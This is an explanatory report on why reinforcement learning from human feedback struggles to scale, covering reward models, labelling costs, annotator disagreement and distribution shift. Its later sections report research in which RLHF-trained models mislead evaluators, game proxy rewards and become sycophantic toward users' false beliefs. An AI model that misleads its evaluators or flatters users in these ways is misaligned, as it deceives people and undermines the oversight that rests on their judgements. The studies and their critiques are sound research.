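# Why reinforcement learning from human feedback struggles to scale, and the distribution shift it causes

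## How does training on human feedback work, and what would it mean for it to scale?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it to turn a language model, which has learned only to continue text, into an assistant whose answers people prefer. People compare answers, a second model learns from their comparisons to give any answer a numerical score, and further training then makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring answers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey of the method's weaknesses, calls these steps feedback collection, reward modelling and policy optimisation. The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt.

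RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022. It is now one of several training stages. The RLHF Book, an online textbook by Nathan Lambert, places it alongside fine-tuning on written examples and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check, such as an answer key or a test suite, computes the reward. RLHF is used for qualities that such checks can't measure, especially style and preferences that people find hard to put into rules.

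### The problem the reward model solved

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to increase it. This works well when someone can write down a formula for the reward, as with the score of a video game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks for which nobody has such a formula. A person could watch and grade every attempt, but the systems of the time needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and grading all of it would have been "prohibitively expensive".

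Christiano and colleagues used a reward model to reduce the human labour needed to train an agent. Contractors watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, which took them three to five seconds. The reward model, a neural network, learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the agent's reward. With 700 choices per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. One robot learned to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, from 900 choices made in under an hour. The contractors judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

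*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to a version of GPT-2, a pretrained language model. It found that 5,000 human choices were enough to train the model to continue a passage in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and it used 60,000 for summarising articles. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) then collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from its model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

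*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to general assistants. Its system, InstructGPT, accepted almost any written instruction, and labellers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Textbooks still teach the InstructGPT recipe, and the walkthrough below uses its figures.

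### From written examples to a score

Training starts with supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The result is the reference policy, the model before any reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues pointed out that imitation training penalises an invented fact no more heavily than an unexpected synonym. It also requires people to write good answers. According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a core intuition behind reinforcement learning from human feedback is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

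So in the next step, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a labeller only has to rank them. Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers between four and nine answers at a time, for 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so a labeller produces many comparisons from one reading of a prompt. The comparisons are noisy, since two of the labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

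The reward model has to turn these wins and losses into scores. Developers usually build it from the fine-tuned language model itself, with the last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, written r(x, y) for prompt x and answer y. What ties the scores to the comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952. According to it, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

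P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

Chess ratings work on the same principle, as Christiano and colleagues noted, because the gap between two players' Elo ratings is used to estimate who will win. If the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the formula gives an 82% chance that the labeller will choose A. If the scores were equal, each answer would have a 50% chance.

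Training compares this prediction with what the labeller did. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the actual choice:

loss = −log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer)

If the labeller chose A, the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If the labeller chose B, it is −log 0.18, or about 1.70. The correction to the scores is also four and a half times larger in the second case, and it lowers A's score and raises B's. Averaged over many thousands of comparisons, these corrections produce scores that match the labellers' choices as closely as the network can manage. To allow for carelessness, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a labeller answers at random one time in ten, however obvious the better option, which would lower the 82% to 79%.

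The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point so that the contractors' own written answers scored zero on average. A score of 3 therefore has meaning only relative to other scores. For example, it predicts that people would prefer this answer to one that scored 2. That prediction is based on the kinds of answers that labellers saw.

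### Training against the score

The last stage uses no human labels. Ouyang and colleagues took another 31,000 prompts, had the policy answer them, and scored each answer with the reward model. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusted the policy in small steps, making answers more probable if they scored better than expected and less probable if they scored worse.

Maximising the score alone can wreck the text. Ziegler and colleagues expected incoherent continuations from their policy if nothing held it back. The standard objective therefore has two parts:

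maximise: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy and π₀ the reference policy. E[r(x, y)] is the expected proxy reward, the average score that the reward model gives to the policy's own answers. It is called a proxy because the score stands in for what people would think of those answers. KL(π ‖ π₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. A larger β keeps the policy near the reference policy (Lambert, *Training Overview*), while a smaller one lets the optimiser move the policy further to increase reward.

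For a single answer y to prompt x, the penalty is β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), where π(y | x) and π₀(y | x) are the probabilities that the trained policy and the reference policy give that answer. If training has made an answer eight times as likely, the natural logarithm is about 2.1, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.21 and a score of 1.5 falls to 1.29. The KL divergence is the average of this logarithm over the answers the trained policy writes, measured in nats. Ziegler and colleagues held one of their experiments at about 8 nats, where a typical answer is some 3,000 times as likely under the trained policy as under the reference policy. Their answers were 24 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, so making each token about 1.4 times as likely is enough to produce that ratio.

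The KL penalty matters here mainly because it keeps the policy's answers close to those the reward model was trained on, where that model's scores are most likely to be right. It also preserves variety, since a policy that gave the same reply to every prompt would be far from the reference policy. In the style experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic, which the labellers had not been asked to judge.

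Training recipes have grown since InstructGPT. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe from 2024 that Lambert describes, uses about a million instruction examples and about a million preference pairs, then adds a small amount of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Leading developers go through many rounds of training and publish little about them. The core of RLHF is still the comparison, the learned score and the limit on drift, and the difficulties in the rest of this report arise from these three parts.

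### Measuring true quality with a simulated labeller

During training, a developer can see the proxy reward rise but needs new human judgements to find out whether the answers are getting better. To plot true quality over a whole training run, researchers would need these judgements at dozens of points, with enough at each point to detect small differences.

Researchers can avoid this problem by simulating the labeller. They choose a known function to serve as the true reward and use it to generate the labels. Christiano and colleagues used the games' real scores, with a program answering each query by picking the clip that had scored more. Ziegler and colleagues used a classifier trained to distinguish positive product reviews from negative ones. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices, they could train a policy nearly as well as with direct access to the classifier.

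Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used the technique in a simulation where true quality could be measured. They treated the score of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the true quality, or gold reward. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used the labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then trained a policy against a proxy alone, while the gold model scored the same answers. Each run gives one curve for the proxy reward the policy was trained to raise and another for the gold reward it was supposed to raise, and measuring the gap between them at every step takes only some computing time.

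The set-up measures the error between a reward model and its labeller. Gao and colleagues noted that it does not measure the error between the labeller and what people really want, which arises, for instance, when a labeller picks an answer that only looks right. The gold model is also more consistent than human labellers. It always picks the answer it scores higher, while InstructGPT's labellers disagreed with each other on more than a quarter of pairs. And because the gold and proxy models are built on the same GPT-3 family, they may share blind spots, which Gao and colleagues listed among the reasons their results might not carry over to human labels. If they do share them, the simulation probably understates the gap that real training opens between the reward model and its labeller. The shape of the simulation's curves is more reliable than the exact numbers.

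### What "scaling" could mean

People who say that RLHF does or does not scale are often talking about different things.

Scaling this training depends partly on whether developers can obtain enough labels. Lambert names two linked challenges in preference data today, the cost and complexity of collecting it and the need for it to be on-policy, which means that the labelled answers should come from the model in training or a closely related model. Labels on an older model's answers become less useful as the model changes, so developers generally need to keep collecting new ones.

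Scaling also depends on whether the labels stay correct as the tasks get harder. The method assumes that judging an output is easier than producing it, which is true for backflips and short summaries. Stiennon and colleagues observed that anyone can catch a bad summary by reading the original, but they expected more capable systems to make subtler mistakes. As early as 2019, Ziegler and colleagues' summarisers learned to copy whole sentences from the source, possibly because some labellers used copying as a quick test of accuracy. More labels of that kind would have reinforced the habit.

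Scaling also depends on whether answers keep improving with more labels, larger models or more computing power, assuming the labels are plentiful and correct. More labels and a larger reward model should make the proxy for human preferences more accurate, though how much more has to be measured. Further training against an unchanged reward model adds no information about what people want, and past some point it can make the answers worse.

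A developer could collect enough labels but not accurate ones, or the reverse. A company with a large budget can buy millions of labels on questions its labellers cannot answer. A mathematician's labels might all be accurate, but far too few.

### Why scarce labels lead to distribution shift

The shortage of labels and the drift of the policy are parts of one mechanism. In Ziegler and colleagues' style experiments, the policy wrote 2 million answers during training, while people had made only 5,000 choices. The reward model therefore had to score about 400 answers for every human judgement behind it, which it could do only by generalising from the labelled sample. This is reasonable at first, because the policy still writes the sort of answers that the labellers saw. But training is meant to change what the policy writes, so the answers that need scoring become steadily less like the labelled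 ones. This difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on is called distribution shift. Ziegler and colleagues warned in their first paper on language that a reward model trained on the original model's samples will face a large shift if the trained policy ends up very different.

In one test, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the human comparisons at the start of training. On the Atari game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. This may be because a beginner at Pong loses many points and rarely wins one, so the early clips taught the reward model about losing points but not about scoring them. By the time the agent could return every ball, its play no longer resembled the labelled clips. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep labelling while the agent learns,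 which brings back some of the human work the reward model was meant to save.

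## Why do human labels become the bottleneck?

Suppose a training run samples one million answers, and a person takes three minutes to read two of them and choose the better one. Both numbers are assumptions, though the first is modest, since the policy in Ziegler and colleagues' style experiments generated twice as many. If each answer appears in one comparison, the 500,000 comparisons take 25,000 hours. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need twelve and a half years to judge each pair once, for a single run.

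Real comparison datasets are mostly about this size or smaller. InstructGPT's rankings for 33,000 prompts amount to between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, describes a standard pipeline that produces 100,000 to 500,000 pairs. Even with 500,000 pairs, a developer could label each answer in the example run only once. Datasets in specialist fields can be far smaller. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test of how well reward models judge legal answers, contains 1,331 pairs. Leading developers publish little about how many pairs they collect. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, as of 2026, no developer had released an open model with all of its human preference data and an account of how the data was collected.

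### Longer answers take longer to compare

Three minutes is enough only for short answers. At 250 words a minute (another assumption), reading two 400-word answers takes just over three minutes, but reading two 10,000-word reports takes 80. At that length, covering the same million answers would take about 670,000 hours. Some comparisons also require more than reading. To compare two code changes, a labeller has to understand the program they modify and probably run both versions. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, and anyone comparing two transcripts has to find the steps that mattered.

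One way to reduce the labeling work is to leave out long material. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey by Stephen Casper and colleagues, describes this as a trade-off. Including long conversations makes feedback slower or worse, and excluding them leaves the reward model with little evidence about them, so training works less well on long conversations either way.

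Another response is to hurry the labellers. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found that more than half of those given an estimated time per task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. People who answer a union's survey may be unhappier than other workers. Still, a labeller who runs out of time has to choose something, and the dataset doesn't show which choices were hurried guesses.

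### One comparison carries little information

However long the reading takes, the reward model usually receives one binary choice. A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit of information, and an unreliable choice carries less. To estimate how much less, take the 73% agreement rate among InstructGPT's labellers, and suppose that every pair has a right answer, which each labeller independently finds with probability p. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

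p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73, which gives p ≈ 0.84

information per label = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) ≈ 0.36 bits

On these assumptions, three minutes of reading yields about a third of a bit. Rankings make better use of a labeller's time. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, but many of them follow from others (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C). Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, so a full ranking carries at most 18.5 bits rather than 36.

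A choice between two responses also doesn't show how much better the preferred one was. Casper and colleagues give an example with two types of behaviour. An evaluator always values type A at 1. The evaluator values type B at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks its merits in the other 60% and values it at 0. Type A therefore wins 60% of comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry model gives it a score about 0.4 higher than type B's. Training would favour A, even though the evaluator values B at 4 on average.

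Developers often ask labellers to record the strength of a preference. Lambert describes an early interface that collected ratings on an eight-point scale, which the developers then reduced to a binary signal to train the reward model. *ResponseRank* (2025) proposes a way to learn from preference strength. Its experiments use MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts and two crowdworkers label each pair of responses. Of the labels left after filtering for length, 26.32% were ties. *ResponseRank* excluded them from both training and testing, so the work of labelling them had no effect on the reward model.

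### People disagree with each other and with themselves

Casper and colleagues report agreement rates of 63% to 77% in three early projects, including InstructGPT. Written criteria do not remove the disagreement. *LegalRewardBench* gave its annotators detailed scoring guidelines, but agreement was still only around 80% in a double-blind check of 5% of the pairs (about 67).

Some of the variation comes from people changing their own answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people chose between answers from an assistant that stores information about its users. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small enough that the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower, and the choices were a matter of personal taste. Still, we cannot expect a reward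 model to predict a choice that the same person would not make again.

Labelers may disagree because one of them clicked carelessly, because the two responses are about equally good, or because they want different things from an assistant. Only the first is necessarily a mistake. Casper and colleagues point out that standard methods treat all of this disagreement as noise, so the majority's preference wins. More labels will average out the careless clicks, but where people want different things, they only show more clearly what the majority wants.

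A common remedy is to buy several labels per pair and keep the pairs on which people agree. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends three labellers, at $2 to $5 per comparison, and discarding any pair with less than 70% agreement. When three people vote, a two-to-one split is 67% agreement, so only unanimous pairs survive. The cost of this rule follows from the agreement rate. If u is the share of unanimous pairs, then two labellers picked at random agree on all of those and on a third of the rest:

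0.73 = u + (1 − u)/3, which gives u ≈ 0.60

At InstructGPT's rate of agreement, the developer would throw away two pairs in five and pay for about five labels for every pair kept.

### Does the filtering help?

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, tested this at Meta, where they train chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They had three annotators judge each pair of replies in a sample of user traffic, then built three training sets from the labels. The first contained only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed, the second contained every label, including contradictory ones, and the third contained one randomly chosen label per pair. They trained reward models on these sets and tested them on data with one random label per pair and on data where all three annotators agreed.

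The repeated experiment used two kinds of reward model. A pointwise model scores each answer separately, as in the standard recipe. A pairwise model reads both answers and picks one. The table gives the percentage of test pairs on which each model's choice matched the label.

| Training data | Pointwise, single-label test | Pointwise, unanimous test | Pairwise, single-label test | Pairwise, unanimous test |
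|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 59.01 | 66.84 | 59.10 | 67.08 |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.02 | 70.86 | 60.60 | 72.87 |
| All labels | 58.94 | 70.59 | 61.50 | 72.08 |
| One random label per pair | 60.18 | 70.96 | 60.70 | 72.50 |

Training on unanimous pairs moved the pointwise model's accuracy from 59.01% to 59.02% on the single-label test, which looks like no progress. But it raised the model's accuracy by four points on the unanimous test. The pairwise model improved on both tests, and by much more on the unanimous one.

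Noise in the test labels hides the improvement. Where annotators split two to one, a randomly chosen label contradicts the majority a third of the time, so even a model that always predicted the majority's choice would be marked wrong on a third of those pairs. Including the disputed pairs may not fully explain why the overall gain was so small. If the baseline did no better than chance on them, its two scores imply that slightly more than half the pairs were unanimous, and a four-point gain on the unanimous pairs should raise the overall score by about two points. The pointwise models gained between zero and 1.2 points. Luck in the random draw of labels or slightly worse predictions on the disputed pairs could account for the difference. Nie and colleagues concluded that single-label tests are too noisy to reliably tell a trained model from an untrained one.

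Noise in the training labels did much less harm. The pointwise model trained on one random label per pair scored 70.96% on the unanimous test, against 70.86% for the model trained only on unanimous pairs. Random errors largely cancel over many pairs, while consistent preferences add up. The random-label set also kept the disputed pairs, and its larger size may have made up for its noisier labels. For a developer with a fixed budget, the result favours buying one label per pair for training and saving repeated labels for a smaller test set.

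That advice may not apply to other tasks. The annotators were judging how engaging a reply was, and Nie and colleagues caution that work requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement. Collecting more labels also does not remove errors that most annotators share. Unanimous pairs are probably easier to judge, so the model's 71% accuracy on them overstates how well it judges ordinary conversations.

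### From crowd ratings to professional work

Harder tasks need labellers who know the subject, and the labelling industry has changed to supply them. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese translation of a magazine feature by Josh Dzieza, draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. According to the feature, thousands of workers at firms such as Scale AI and Surge AI wrote sample replies for ChatGPT and rated its answers. Models trained on ratings became good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much practical work. Programming was an exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. AI companies have since paid professionals in other fields to write down what counts as good work.

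Some of these professionals write rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a good answer must meet. Others write exemplary answers, or explain step by step how they reached one. Some write problems that current models fail to solve. A single task often takes hours. A comparison ranks only one pair of answers, but a rubric applies to any number of answers to the same prompt, so an expert's time yields more graded answers if another model can do the grading.

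Pay varies widely. The workers surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity earned a median of $15 an hour. Fortune (2026) found job postings at Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data, that paid from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. Mercor's website claimed an average of $86. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (October 2026) reported rates of $150 an hour or more, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising $400 for attorneys. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) described doctors and lawyers training models through Mercor, and cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was working with former investment bankers.

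Most of the headcounts come from the companies themselves. Mercor told Fortune that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, when its website listed payments to experts of about $2 million a day. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 workers with degrees, according to 凤凰网's translation. Such a total is a poor guide to how many people are available for a particular job.

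Advertised rates also don't show what workers earn or how carefully they can work. Several of Dzieza's interviewees described projects that stopped without warning, then resumed with harder tasks and lower pay. One retail specialist wrote problems meant to defeat a model, and the time she was allowed for each fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She turned off the software that monitored her computer and asked ChatGPT and Copilot for help, which the data companies strictly forbid, so her employer paid for human expertise but received work partly written by machines. Casper and colleagues had warned in 2023 that workers were increasingly passing their tasks to chatbots.

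Developers also have to book expert labelling in mathematics and coding weeks ahead. Lambert describes suppliers as short of labellers and inclined to favour large or famous customers. In an example contract worth about $500,000, labels arrive in weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer should expect to discard more of the early batches while both sides settle what they want. The developer hopes to see the model improving by the fourth or fifth week. If it isn't, the remaining batches still arrive, with labels on answers from a model the team may no longer trust.

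### Old and new labels must follow the same rules

Developers rarely collect all their labels at once, so they combine batches gathered months apart. This works only if labellers mean the same thing by "better" each time. Nie and colleagues kept their guidelines nearly constant and retrained their reward model as new batches arrived between September and December 2024. The model's accuracy on one type of conversation data from the September batch rose from 72.5% to 74.2%, so the later labels had not undermined the earlier ones. The researchers credited the steady guidelines, although they did not compare them with changing ones.

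Even careful, correct labels can become less useful as products and developers' ideas of a good answer change. The twelfth version of Meta's chatbot used far too many emojis, and the team adjusted its guidelines and its mix of data for later versions. If earlier labellers rewarded emojis and later ones marked them down, a reward model trained on both sets of labels would learn a compromise that neither group wanted. The developer would then have to relabel the old pairs, discard them or accept the conflict.

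### What more money would buy

Leading laboratories may be able to afford all this. The table below shows the cost of comparing every pair once in the million-answer example, excluding the labelling company's charges.

| Hourly pay | Short answers (25,000 hours) | Long reports (about 670,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| $15, the median in the worker survey | $375,000 | $10 million |
| $86, Mercor's claimed average | $2.15 million | $57 million |
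| $400, the rate advertised for attorneys | $10 million | $267 million |

Leading laboratories can afford human labels for short answers. At Mercor's average rate, the whole example costs about half of what the company says it pays its contractors in a day. Smaller teams can less easily afford this, and Lambert notes that many new projects use AI feedback instead of human data. For long reports that need a lawyer's judgement, the bill would be large even for a leading laboratory, and it would cover only one opinion per pair.

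With a larger budget, a developer can hire more labellers, average out random mistakes, and relabel data when the guidelines change. Higher pay will also attract more experts, but new specialists can't be trained quickly, so in narrow fields it may mainly move the same people between projects. Waiting time is harder to remove. With enough labellers working in parallel, a developer could get through 500,000 comparisons in days, but each comparison of two long reports would still take 80 minutes. Reinforcement learning updates the policy after each batch of answers, so a run that relied on people for every reward would have to wait for them at every update. This delay is a strong reason to use a reward model even when the labelling budget is generous.

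Spending more money does not settle disagreements about what makes an answer good. A binary choice also provides at most one bit of information, however much a developer spends on it. Developers can pay for richer feedback, such as corrections or written comments, but this takes more effort per answer.

### Which problems are fundamental?

Casper and colleagues list 23 problems with RLHF. They class 13 as tractable, meaning developers could address them while still using RLHF, and 10 as fundamental, meaning overcoming them would require a method that is no longer a form of RLHF.

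Six of the tractable problems concern human feedback: choosing representative labellers and getting good work from them, labellers' harmful biases, sabotage of the data, careless mistakes, labellers' inability to see everything relevant to a judgement, and biased selection of the examples they see. To reduce careless mistakes, the survey recommends better working conditions and quality checks. The workers' accounts of short time limits and inadequate training suggest that parts of the industry have not adopted these remedies, so even tractable problems can persist for years.

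The survey lists four fundamental problems with human feedback. Good data costs more than poor data, and richer forms of feedback take more effort than simple ones. People cannot judge performance well on difficult tasks, and a model can mislead them into approving bad answers. The first two problems seem less serious than the word "fundamental" suggests. Casper and colleagues call these trade-offs unavoidable in practice, but any method that relies on people's judgement faces them, and a larger budget eases both.

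The survey also classes most of the reward model's problems as fundamental. A single score cannot represent people who want different things, and a reward model can generalise badly even from correct labels. Training the reward model and the policy together causes distribution shift, which the survey classes as tractable because developers can collect fresh labels as the policy changes. Collecting those labels involves all the costs and delays described above.

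Casper and colleagues admit that the two categories have no sharp boundary and that some of their classifications are borderline. Their case is clearest for difficult tasks. A developer can pay a labeller to spend a whole day on one comparison, but if the labeller can't tell which answer is correct, the extra time may not improve the label.

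## What happens when labellers can no longer judge the answers?

A labeller who can't tell which of two answers is correct still has to pick one. If labellers guess, their errors are random and largely cancel out over many labels. But if one labeller picks the answer that sounds more confident, others who can't tell either will probably pick it too. When that answer is wrong, the error is systematic, and collecting more labels only reinforces it in the reward model.

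Suppose each labeller judges 70% of pairs correctly and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote is then right 78% of the time with three labellers, 92% with 11, and 98% with 25. If the labellers are instead all wrong about the same 30% of pairs, a majority vote is right 70% of the time, however many labellers vote.

Extra labels also make the reward model more confident in the mistake. A simple way to estimate the share of people who prefer the wrong answer is to count the votes after adding one imaginary vote to each side, so that a single label doesn't count as certainty. If every labeller picks the wrong answer, the estimate is 67% after one vote, 92% after ten and 99% after a hundred. In the Bradley–Terry model, these correspond to score gaps of 0.7, 2.4 and 4.6 in the wrong answer's favour. Keeping only unanimous pairs would not remove any of these mistakes.

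In practice, raters' errors are partly independent and partly shared. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had 475 people check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini for factual accuracy. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of about five or six raters was right 80.6% of the time. If the errors had been independent, a vote of five would have been right about 90% of the time, so the raters' mistakes must have clustered on the same sentences. Some of those sentences may have been merely hard, so that people guessed, but the extra raters still produced little more than a third of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed.

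### Does training make wrong answers more convincing?

Labellers' systematic errors matter more in RLHF than in an ordinary survey, because training reinforces whatever scores well. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem.

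For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only a few simple tests of their own. Then 35 freelancers judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

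| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Mistaken judgements, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose while correctness barely changed. In the first setting, the evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. They don't seem to have become careless, since the evaluators who checked programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, and those models misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

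Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that this was a realistic test. They found that the experiment's code cut the reading texts, which average about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500. According to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the shortened texts no longer contained enough information for the policy to answer the question. The reward model saw no text at all, so it had no way to recognise a right answer. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

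Chandna and colleagues then corrected the setting that used the general reward model. Both models received the full text, and the policy was a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they restored the shortened texts but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. They tested only this setting and did not repeat the human evaluation. They still consider the underlying risk plausible, and say it has already appeared in products trained on user feedback.

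The critique seriously weakens the claim that an ordinary training run teaches a model to mislead people. The human results still show what can happen when the reward cannot reflect whether an answer is correct, as when labellers can't check it. But the policy in the original experiment usually couldn't find the right answer either. A highly capable model might find it, and in the corrected experiment, giving the right answer was a good way to earn a high score. Neither experiment tested a policy that could find the right answer when its labellers could not recognise it.

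### Do labels reward flattery?

People also approve of flawed answers because of their style. Wen and colleagues cite studies in which evaluators accepted such answers when they were assertive, long or agreeable. They also describe a study in which researchers trained a model against a reward model learned from upvotes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The trained model's answers became longer and worse.

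Recent work has concentrated on sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with a user's views even when they are wrong. Sycophancy led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025. A common explanation is that labellers prefer to be agreed with. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using three datasets of human comparisons. An AI grader, which matched human judgements about 92% of the time, scored how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

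The preference for agreement was small. In HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs, less agreeable in 24.9% and equally agreeable in the rest. In Chatbot Arena, it was more agreeable in 28.4% and less agreeable in 19.8%. In Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries, it was more agreeable in 15.8% and less agreeable in 14.3%. When one answer was more agreeable than the other, people chose it 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. This was often the right choice, because the user's claim was valid.

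The datasets differed most when users were wrong. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points and HH-RLHF's crowdworkers by 3.4, while Community Alignment's annotators favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3. Sycophancy in human labels therefore varies, and a developer can reduce it by changing the labellers and their instructions.

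A small bias in the labels can still become a large one in the policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the conditions for this from the standard training objective. The policy that maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence has an exact form:

π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the reference policy agrees with it 20% of the time. Labellers prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 55% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.2 in the Bradley–Terry model. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, so the policy now agrees 65% of the time. If the reference policy had agreed only 1% of the time, the same bias would have raised this to 7%.

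The example assumes that all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers another, and that training reaches its optimum, which real runs only approximate. But its 55% preference for agreement is weaker than the average in two of the three datasets, even if much of the preference in those datasets was for agreeing with users who were right. The small biases that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured are therefore compatible with noticeable sycophancy after training.

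Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken opinion, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then used best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. As n grew, agreement with the false belief increased on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and decreased on the others.

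A reward model can also score an answer correctly at first but misjudge it when the user suggests a wrong one. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often this happened. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the rate ranged from 22% to 55% across five reward models. Within one family, the 8-billion-parameter model made this error less often than the 0.6-billion-parameter model on all four tests, so a larger reward model may help. Removing the internal signal for agreement had mixed results, and on one mathematics test it raised one model's rate from 76% to 89%.

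Better labels alone would not remove all sycophancy. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile directly before the question, without any further training, inappropriate agreement rose by seven percentage points across 14 models.

### Helping people find errors

Developers can also help labellers judge better. In one approach, a second model reads an answer and points out possible errors, and the labeller decides whether the criticisms are correct. This relies on errors being easier to confirm than to find. A programmer may miss a security flaw in a long program but recognise it once the model points to the line.

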